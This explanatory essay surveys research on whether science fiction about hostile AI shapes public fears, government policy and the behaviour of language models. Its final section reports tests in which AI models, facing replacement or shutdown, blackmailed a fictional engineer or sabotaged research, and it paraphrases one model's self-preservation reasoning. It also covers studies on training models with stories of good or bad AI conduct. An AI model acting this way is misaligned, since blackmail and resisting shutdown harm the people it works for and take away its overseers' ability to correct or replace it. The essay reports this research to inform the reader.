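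Carpenter and Young questioned a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Some read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. Before giving their opinion of the weapons, half answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. The other half answered those questions afterwards.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. The phrase had not increased opposition in an earlier survey by Carpenter either, and she concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever anyone calls them. When Carpenter and Young let people explain their opposition in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide to kill.

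Heavy viewers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and answering the film questions first made them more opposed still. The first finding doesn't show that films caused the opposition, because people chose how much science fiction to watch. The second is better evidence that films have some effect, because the order of the questions was random. It applies only to the most devoted fans, though, and small groups within a survey sometimes produce striking results by chance.

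The London fans who liked robots and the American fans who opposed robot weapons don't contradict each other, because a person can be fond of R2-D2 and still not want a machine choosing whom to shoot. But the findings depend heavily on what researchers ask about. Science fiction fans may be more enthusiastic than other people about robots in general and more alarmed about robot weapons.

### Showing people a film

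Appel and colleagues tested whether a film could make people more willing to use a robot by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine, and does not involve robots. Afterwards the students rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how clear an idea they had of robots that care for old people, how well such robots fitted their principles, and how willing they would be to use one.

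The students who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of care robots, by a full point on the five-point scale. They were only 0.16 of a point more willing to use one, a difference that could easily have been chance. When the students answered again online about two weeks later, the results were almost the same, with differences of 0.97 of a point for clarity and 0.12 for willingness.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film had an indirect effect. It gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea felt that the robot suited them better, and students who felt that way were more willing to use one. This chain was statistically significant both times, but the experiment tested only the first step. The later steps are correlations between the students' answers, and people who like the thought of a robot might feel that they understand it better. If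 the chain is real, something else must have cancelled it out, since the total effect was close to zero. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may put some people off, and they warn that 56 people may be too few to detect a small total effect.

Absorption doesn't explain the results either. Students were equally absorbed in both films, with average scores of about 5.2 out of 7, and the results did not depend on how absorbed a student was.

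*Robot & Frank* is a gentle film, and Appel and colleagues note that a story about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect. Brewer and colleagues describe a separate experiment that came closer to testing this. Participants read a text presenting AI either as progress or as a danger out of control, with pictures of either helpful robots or villains such as Skynet. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw the alarming text with villains and highest among those who saw the optimistic text with helpful robots. This suggests that a film image can strengthen an argument it fits. But seeing a still picture of a villain beside a text is very different from watching a whole film, in which the audience gets to know the villain and usually sees it lose.

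The best evidence that frightening fiction can change attitudes comes from research that isn't about AI. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 students. Some read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government makes children fight to the death on television, and watched scenes from the film. A control group saw nothing. Everybody then rated how justifiable various actions against an unjust government were, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

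Across the three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the average rating for violent protest from 21 to 27 and for armed rebellion from 20 to 27. Ratings for peaceful civil disobedience did not rise. In the second experiment, violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* car-chase films had no significant effect, so violence alone did not explain the change. In the third, one group saw real news about violent protests in Thailand, including footage of tear gas and bloody injuries. The news had little effect, and people who had seen *The Hunger Games* were more willing to justify violence than those who had seen the news.

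*The Hunger Games* did not make people more cynical about politics, although its villains are politicians. Average trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 after the story and 37 without it. People took more from what the heroine does than from who her enemies are. If films about hostile AI work the same way, they might change people's views on what is justified to stop a dangerous machine more than their views on how likely such a machine is, but no one has shown this. The effects were also modest, and Jones and Paris measured them immediately after the story. They wrote in Good Authority that dystopian fiction by itself is very unlikely to send anyone into the streets.

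The most obvious experiment would be to show people a film such as *The Terminator* or *M3GAN* and ask how afraid they are of AI, immediately afterwards and again some weeks later. None of these researchers did this, and it would be hard to do well because so many people have already seen the famous films or know their plots.

### What a direct warning does

Non-fiction can change opinions of AI fairly quickly. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and asked for their views before and after they read a set of articles. One group of 97 people read the study's "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

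These readers came to view AI's effect on society more negatively and became less confident that testing could make AI safe. The evidence that both views changed was very strong, but the strength of the evidence doesn't measure the size of the changes. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether people will lose control of AI, the fear closest to a robot rebellion story.

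The main part of the experiment had 718 other participants and tested language that makes AI sound human. For instance, some read that nobody knows how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind the models. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to a text's claims about AI than to how human it makes AI sound. This fits Carpenter and Young's finding that the phrase "killer robots" had no general effect.

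A talk can also change minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarized the argument for 13 minutes, answered objections from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people, surveyed both before and after the event, estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies go ahead largely unimpeded.

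The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, although 61 per cent of the audience didn't change their answer. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 percentage points, and none lowered their estimate. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

This audience was not typical, since its members had chosen to attend a talk on how AI might kill everyone and already thought the chance of that was about 50%. Some may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker was also one of the two people who reported the results. Neither study followed up with participants, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

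The sizes of these effects can't be compared directly with those of a film, because the researchers asked different people different questions. The effects still make it less likely that fixed opinions of AI are the only reason films seem to have little effect. An article or a talk tells people that something is true and gives reasons, whereas most viewers of *The Terminator* know they aren't meant to believe in Skynet.

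### Sixty students in Budapest

People can use a film to think about AI even when they know it isn't a forecast. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) separated what people can imagine from what they expect, which surveys often don't distinguish. They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022 and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics and anyone who worked in computing. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

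In interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, the researchers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student thought would really happen. They also asked about science fiction, but 50 of the 60 students brought it up unprompted. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had mentioned it unprompted.

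Vicsek and Pinter take this as a sign that even people who feel unaffected by science fiction may draw on it. That is reasonable, but the seven may still have been right about themselves. A student might mention *The Matrix* because it is a quick way to describe a fear that came from somewhere else. About a third of the students used films as this kind of shorthand. When asked to describe a terrible future, one answered only "Like the Matrix!"

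Other students borrowed a whole plot. One described a world in flames, where people flee and fight a civil war against robots, followed by a robot dictatorship where the surviving humans live in small communities. He said this was probably from a film, but he didn't know which one. Vicsek and Pinter call such a plot a narrative template, a familiar story with set roles and turning points that people use to picture an unfamiliar future. Unlike a label, a template includes an enemy and a sequence of events. People can also pick up a template without seeing the film it came from. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another didn't watch science fiction at all and knew about machine takeovers from other people and internet jokes.

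Not all the templates were about violence. One student feared that robots would do everything and leave people sitting at home feeling useless, as in *Wall-E*. In that film, humans on a spaceship have grown too fat and idle to walk.

### Good futures are harder to describe

The same students found it much harder to describe a good future. They hoped that AI would cure diseases or do dangerous jobs, but usually said so in a sentence or two. One said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer, without explaining how. Others described a future much like the present, with smart homes or robots that cook and wash up. Vicsek and Pinter call this the imagination gap, meaning that people picture bad AI futures more easily and in more detail than good ones.

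More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to imagine. Some who said the good future was easier seemed to mean that they preferred it. One explained that he thought it was more likely and wanted it to happen.

Ease was by far the most common theme in the good futures, with robots serving people and making daily life comfortable. Many robot rebellion stories, including *R.U.R.*, begin this way. A few students took their good future from the opening scenes of science fiction films, before anything goes wrong.

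Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people are willing to imagine a better future but lack stories about one. Their interviews are stronger evidence that people have trouble imagining such a future than that a lack of stories is the cause. A good future may be harder to describe even without any films, because a comfortable life has fewer events than a disaster. Several students similarly said that films need conflict to attract an audience. A hopeful story also doesn't automatically shape how people picture AI. *Star Trek* has shown a mostly happy future with helpful computers since 1966, yet only five of the 1,936 Americans in Brewer and colleagues' survey mentioned it as their first thought about AI, against 35 for *Terminator* or Skynet.

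To close the gap, Vicsek and Pinter recommend an exercise called backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Experts who tried it with AI produced more detailed hopes than the students did. But the experts also knew far more about AI, so this doesn't show that the exercise would work for everybody.

### A danger for somebody else's lifetime

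Most of the students thought the films were exaggerated. Only two called science fiction highly realistic and six called it entirely unrealistic, while nearly everyone else found some truth in it. They rejected the plots but took seriously the underlying problems, such as depending on machines or losing control of them. Vicsek and Pinter cite earlier British research by Jenny Kitzinger, which similarly found that most people did not treat science fiction films about biotechnology as a simple guide to what would really happen.

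Many of the students also thought that something like the worst films might happen, but only in 100 or 200 years. This lets a person agree that machines could take over without worrying about it. Vicsek and Pinter fear that it also distorts public debate, because the most memorable risks seem remote, while no famous story is about nearer ones such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. Their interviews can't show whether this happens among the public as a whole. American polls suggest that people do worry about nearer risks, such as misinformation and loss of privacy, even without a famous story about them.

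The films made a few students more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. These students found the portrayal of AI so relentlessly negative that they reacted against it. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real warning because it sounds like the plot of a film. If so, the stories could make some people less afraid than they ought to be.

### After ChatGPT

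ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the two rounds of interviews. In the first round, many students had never knowingly used AI, apart from assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI, so they had little besides films to go on. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about their own experience and less about films. They also worried more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions by computers. In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed AI would not make real art for a very long time, if ever, but that assumption had almost disappeared by 2024.

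Some students found that using AI showed how exaggerated the films were. Others thought that if a computer could already hold a fluent conversation, the films might not be so far-fetched. Even after using AI, many still found it hard to imagine a good future in any detail.

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students in each round, so some of the change could come from differences between the groups. Sixty students in one capital city can't represent Hungary or the world. They were young and educated, and according to earlier research such people may be less afraid of AI than others. The films they mentioned were Western, mostly from Hollywood, so the results might differ in a country with strong science fiction of its own. The second round ended in February 2025, before the 2026 warnings about rogue AI agents, and students interviewed now might not put the danger 100 years away.

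### Everybody knows the Terminator

In the Budapest interviews, 50 of 60 students mentioned fiction, compared with only 11 per cent of Americans in Brewer and colleagues' survey and an even smaller share of respondents in Cave and Coughlan's British survey. Much of this difference probably comes from the method. Survey respondents only had to say in a few words what AI is, whereas the Budapest interviewers talked to each student for at least half an hour and asked for the worst future imaginable, which has been a subject of science fiction for a century.

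The student who had never seen *The Terminator* illustrates a more serious problem with the surveys. They test for the influence of films by comparing people who watch them with people who don't. If the plot reaches everybody through jokes, news pictures and conversation, the two groups will differ very little, even if it has affected them both. Cultivation theory is hard to test for the same reason, since it is about a whole culture and almost nobody lives outside it. A weak correlation therefore can't prove that a century of robot rebellion stories has had no effect on fear, but it does count against the simpler claim that people fear AI because they watch too many films.

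The evidence that these stories shape what people imagine is more direct, but it comes from a much smaller group. The Budapest students said they used film plots to imagine bad futures. Imagining these futures did not automatically make them afraid. Most could describe the end of the world in detail and then explain why they didn't expect it.

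## Have these stories influenced politicians and campaigners?

A film may affect government policy without frightening the whole public if it influences the president. Two American presidents watched films about dangerous computers at Camp David, the presidential retreat, and later signed orders on computer security or AI. There is good evidence of the film's influence in only one of the two cases.

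### Reagan's question

*WarGames* opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983. A teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer by telephone and starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war. The computer, which the military has connected to its missiles, keeps playing and nearly launches them in order to win, not out of resentment.

Ronald Reagan watched the film the following night. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs what happened next from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. A few days later (on 8 June, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*), Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described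 the plot in detail while some lawmakers suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan had thought.

After fifteen months of memos and studies, Reagan signed NSDD-145 in 1984, a classified directive on the security of computers and telecommunications. Its drafters warned that hostile foreign powers were already breaking into American systems on a large scale, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same.

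Vessey could answer quickly because a few government experts had worried about this for more than a decade. Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, had described the danger in April 1967, just before the Pentagon built the forerunner of the internet. Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and an old friend of Ware's, worked out Vessey's answer and became the directive's main author. Latham knew that the National Security Agency (NSA) had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and reasoned that other countries could one day do the same to the United States.

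Ware had helped the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes. They doubted that a boy could reach a military computer by dialling one telephone number after another, so they asked him. He told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open. According to Kaplan, Reagan's viewing brought Ware's concerns to senior policymakers for the first time, sixteen years after Ware had written them down.

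This is the strongest case of a film changing a decision. The experts already had the evidence and the remedy, but no president had asked them for either. Another event might have prompted the same question a few years later, because government offices were quickly buying computers. The directive had less effect than Reagan intended. It made the NSA, which the law barred from spying on Americans, responsible for securing private computers as well as the government's. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected and got a law passed that overrode the directive.

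New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) also credits the film with an anti-hacking law that developed into today's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Lawmakers watched clips of it at their hearings, but they were already debating whether to legislate, so the clips may only have illustrated a problem they knew about. Reagan was also an unusually receptive viewer. He once told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that their countries would unite if aliens invaded, and he borrowed language for his 1983 speech on missile defence from a council led by two science fiction writers.

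*WarGames* seems to have influenced Reagan's government through its depiction of hacking. Vessey and Latham took Reagan's question to be about people breaking into computers, and the directive dealt with that. The film also shows a computer that can start a war by itself, as Colossus can, but this danger plays no part in Kaplan's account of the policy.

### A weekend with the Entity

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and directed officials to draw up standards for testing and guidance on labelling AI-generated content. In *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief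 of staff. Reed told them that if Biden hadn't been concerned about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

Two days after the signing, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's rogue AI, the Entity, had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The article quoted the same remark by Reed, but the remark doesn't support this claim. Reed said only that the film gave Biden more to worry about, and the rest of his interview makes clear that Biden was already worried.

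Biden's cabinet had discussed AI at two meetings, and so had his council of science advisers. He had questioned technology executives and campaigners about it. In June, before the film opened in July, he told a group in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Reed also described Biden seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and hearing software that can imitate a person's voice from three seconds of speech. Biden worried that criminals would use cloned voices to cheat older people by phone.

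In *Dead Reckoning*, the Entity also imitates a friend's voice, so the film may have made that danger more vivid to Biden. But he had already heard real voice cloning, which is a simpler explanation for his wanting labels on AI-generated material. The only evidence that the film influenced him is a lighthearted remark by an aide who was promoting the order. At most, the film reinforced a decision already prepared over months of meetings.

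### Frankenstein in a resolution about liability

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution adopted in February that year, opens with much older stories. It says that people have "fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines" and mentions Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague, Čapek's robot and Pygmalion, the sculptor in classical myth whose statue comes to life. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a commentary for technology lawyers, joked that it was unclear whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislators.

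The demands that follow the opening are much drier. Members of the European Parliament wanted to know who should pay when a robot that learns from experience injures somebody and nobody can trace the harm to a particular manufacturer, owner or user. They also proposed a register of advanced robots and a European agency with technical expertise, and wanted such robots to carry a "black box" that records how they reach decisions. None of this had immediate legal force. According to the Parliament's own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, members were asking the European Commission to propose a law.

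One demand does recall the rebellion story, because members considered it essential that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times". But a faulty driverless car would be reason enough to ask for that. The opening lines don't mention a revolt, and members could have cut them without changing any of the demands.

Members also seem to have paid little attention to what Čapek wrote. They asked for a definition of smart robots that took into account their "absence of life in the biological sense", which would exclude the Robots of *R.U.R.* They credited Čapek with coining the word "robot", which he said came from his brother.

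They made more use of Asimov, reasoning that because nobody can translate his Three Laws into machine code, the Laws must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots. This is a sensible reading of Asimov, whose robots often get into trouble by following the Laws. But the argument appears in the background to the resolution, and the detailed proposals on liability don't depend on it.

### The campaign that said it wasn't about the Terminator

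The stories were more obviously useful to campaigners who were trying to stop people from building autonomous weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed the leading figures of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and observed its main events.

In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter argued that the campaigners were reacting to real developments in weapons, not to films. In 2009, scientists and philosophers who worried about military robots formed a committee. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped found it, doubted that a robot could tell a soldier from a civilian, as the laws of war require. Established disarmament groups refused to help the committee because they feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood scares. Human Rights Watch led the campaign, which didn't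 begin until April 2013.

If Carpenter is right about that refusal, robot films did affect an important decision, but they held the campaign back, because groups that might have acted earlier stayed away from a danger that sounded too much like a film.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons eventually chose the name "killer robots", partly because journalists were already using images from science fiction. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, compared this to turning an insult into armour, since campaigners could mention science fiction first and then move on to the real weapons. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, repeatedly told reporters that "we're not talking about the Terminator".

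In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned the Terminator or RoboCop in the formal debate; the speakers who did were defending the weapons and wanted to make the campaign look hysterical. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective and not to demonize the weapons.

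Campaigners didn't avoid fiction as carefully as this suggests. Carpenter's list of references includes "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", a piece by Wareham on the campaign's website from February 2014. The list also includes "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", from the Human Rights Watch website that May. Carpenter blames newspaper editors for many of the sensational headlines, but a newspaper editor can't have chosen the title of an article on the campaign's own site. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes research that gives fiction a larger role, both as a source of stories for these campaigners and in how Cold War officials pictured threats. That is compatible with Carpenter's main argument, because Wareham could use a film to attract readers even though the laws of war were her reason for campaigning.

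### Does the label frighten anybody?

Critics accused the campaign of using the phrase "killer robots" to scare the public, so Carpenter tested it in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans. She explained on the politics blog Duck of Minerva that half the participants read a question in dry military language about weapons that choose their own targets, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question asked whether they supported a campaign to ban "killer robots" or, for half of them, "autonomous weapons".

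The wording made almost no difference, and the small difference was within the survey's margin of error. Nearly 40 per cent of respondents strongly opposed the weapons, and a majority supported the idea of a campaign to ban them. People who had seen *The Terminator* were no more opposed than people who hadn't. With only 500 people in each group, the survey could have missed an effect of a few percentage points, but probably not the large effect that the critics had in mind. The later experiment that Carpenter and Young described for Good Authority also found no general effect.

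A reader of the blog had the opposite worry, that a phrase from a comic book would make a serious subject easy to ridicule. There is no sign in the survey that the phrase reduced support either. Campaigners told Carpenter that they had chosen it mainly to interest journalists, and she thought it had worked. The phrase may have helped the campaign by getting it into the news, even though it didn't change what people thought once they heard about the weapons.

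### Skynet in 2025 and 2026

Politicians have used the *Terminator* films on both sides of recent arguments about AI. In June 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, turned against her party's budget bill because it would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. She had voted for the bill without reading that clause. FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) quotes her as saying that seizing private land "to link the future Skynet is not very Republican".

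Greene's complaint in that sentence was about property, and her other arguments were about states' rights and factory jobs in her district. She also warned that nobody knew what AI could do in ten years, which is closer to the plot of the films. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, and Greene wrote that "humans are safe for now". According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), the Republicans who opposed the clause had cited faked videos, jobs and states' rights. Groups as different as the Teamsters union and the National Association of Evangelicals had also campaigned against it, so it had enough opponents without Greene's reference to Skynet.

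Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, used the same film to criticise the American armed forces. On 11 March 2026 he warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and said that the dystopia in *The Terminator* "could one day come true". Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* reports that he was responding to a dispute in the United States, where the Pentagon had blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let its Claude model be used for mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

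Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* prints the statement in Chinese and English. In it, Jiang also said that China opposes using an advantage in AI to seek military dominance and wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. China had reasons for both positions that were independent of the film. Choosing an American film let Jiang criticize the United States with a story that Americans already knew.

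People who oppose new rules have used the films to make the danger sound childish. The investor Marc Andreessen did this in a 2023 manifesto for faster technological progress. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) note that he dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and connects their views with Frankenstein and the Terminator. They argue that stories about AI's future, whether hopeful or frightening, can narrow the choices governments consider. This may be true, but they analysed three manifestos and did not examine any government decisions.

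On 18 September 2026 Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, published a column titled *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI*. He began with a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and written that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Greenhut joked that such news might send anyone steeped in dystopian films off to build a bunker. His joke about films can't refute the researcher's warning, which was about what AI developers believe.

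Vice President JD Vance did something similar later that month, after a White House meeting with technology executives. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports him saying that many Americans think of AI as Skynet and expect "the terminators" to seize the country's nuclear weapons. "That's just not gonna happen," he said. He then argued against "a massive new regulatory regime", preferring competition between companies and the existing law on faulty products. But he did warn about careless developers and about AI models that help hackers break into computer systems.

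Vance was partly right about the public, since many Americans do fear autonomous AI. But in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, more Americans feared people who might use AI to harm humanity than feared AI acting on its own. Vance's own view of the danger is similar, and ruling out Skynet doesn't reassure people who share that view.

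## Do stories about hostile AI change how AI systems behave?

Training a language model on text about badly behaved AI can make it choose worse actions in tests, and text about well-behaved AI can make it choose better ones. It is much less certain that science fiction in particular has this effect. The claim reached a large audience in May 2026, when the AI company Anthropic linked its Claude model's blackmail attempts in a test to text about evil machines.

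### How a model learns what an AI is like

In the first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust it to better predict the next word in an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet. The model can then continue almost any document, from a recipe to a ghost story, but it isn't yet a reliable assistant. In post-training, developers use example conversations and rewards for good answers to make it play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant.

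To predict stories and conversations well, a model has to learn how different kinds of characters behave, including AIs. Its pretraining data will include plot summaries of *2001* and *The Terminator*, news reports about AI, and papers by safety researchers on how an AI might deceive people. If most of this text describes AI as dangerous, a model that is told it is an AI may predict dangerous behaviour. A model that controls an email account acts on what it predicts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner.

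### The blackmail tests

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave it access to invented emails. Some implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and others that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, according to Anthropic's description, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*.

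The report *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) extended the tests to 16 models from several developers. The tests used fictional companies and people. The models had harmless business goals, could read sensitive information and could send emails without asking anyone. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65 to 96 per cent for leading models.

In one version, the AI's goal was to serve American interests, and a man called Kyle was going to shut it down. A typical model reasoned that blackmailing him was ethically doubtful, but that if he succeeded, the AI could no longer serve those interests. This is very close to Susan Calvin's explanation in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" that the Machines preserve themselves for humanity's sake.

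The researchers wrote in 2025 that models in the blackmail scenario had "calculated it as the optimal path", Fortune (2025) reports. Stories could still have influenced the models, since characters in stories calculate too. The scenario also can't show how often an AI would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers.

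### Anthropic's explanation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes of the behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Claude might have picked up the behaviour from other training, such as training to make it more capable. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

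They think a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools such as email. They argue that when the model faced an unfamiliar situation, it treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what it expected an AI in that story to do. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

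In a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude and much more often under randomly chosen names. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character more than to AI in general, but it doesn't show where the worse behaviour came from.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the model's expectations. They used a language model to write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail. They trained experimental models on these stories before general training in conversation. After training on a large collection of stories and other documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

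About 12,000 of the stories were meant to show good "mental health", with AI characters that set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding them to the other documents cut bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychology mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

The benefit of the documents lasted through a later round of reward-based training. That round also improved a comparison model that had not learned from the documents, which Kutasov and colleagues take as evidence that post-training had not caused the blackmail. But the round used only tasks designed to make a model harmless, so the result can't rule out that Claude's other training, on coding for example, had encouraged the behaviour.

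Another kind of training was more efficient than stories. Across three tests, including one for blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. Training it on thousands of examples in which an AI simply resisted a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude gave users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas, lowered it to about 1 per cent. Learning the reasons for good behaviour seems to have helped more than copying it.

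In public, Anthropic sounded more certain about the cause. On X, it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026). That phrase covers news, forum arguments and research papers as well as fiction, but headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) mentioned only science fiction.

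### Raising models on different text

Four months earlier, Tice and colleagues had tested the idea more directly by pretraining models from scratch. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and were far smaller than the leading commercial models. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most of the material about AI filtered out. Others learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI facing an important decision chose either badly or well.

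The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the situations but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The last column gives results on the covered situations after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

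| Pretraining text | Covered situations | Other situations | Covered, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples helped by far the most, and the benefit carried over to situations the documents had not covered. It worked much better than removing text about AI.

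The results for bad examples are harder to interpret. Spreading these examples throughout pretraining raised the rate of bad behaviour by only six percentage points in the situations they covered and did not change it in others. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

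Bad examples can still do harm, and their timing and concentration clearly matter. When the researchers added them in a short final stage of pretraining, where they made up half of the text, the damage was much greater, carried over to other situations and lasted through post-training. Science fiction is normally scattered through a model's pretraining data, so the model trained with bad examples throughout is probably the closer comparison.

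The drop from 45 to 31 per cent is the main evidence that existing writing about AI does harm, but it should also be treated with caution. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so a score of 45 per cent does not show a preference for bad actions. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever answer came first. Because the researchers presented the answers in both orders, this tendency would pull its score towards 50 per cent. Some of the gap could therefore come from how the models handled multiple-choice questions rather than from what they had learned about AI.

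Pretraining each of these small models cost roughly $35,000, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance. Their models were also too weak to be tested on using email or carrying out a plan. The models instead chose answers from a list, and one that chooses a bad answer would not necessarily blackmail an engineer.

### Was it the science fiction?

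Neither study separates fiction from other writing about AI. Tice and colleagues' filter searched for Skynet and HAL 9000, but also for "OpenAI" and "transformer", the design behind most language models. It flagged more than 9 per cent of the pretraining text, and technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common reasons. The invented bad examples included mock research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction passages and film plots. Removing only novels and films might have had a much smaller effect, or none.

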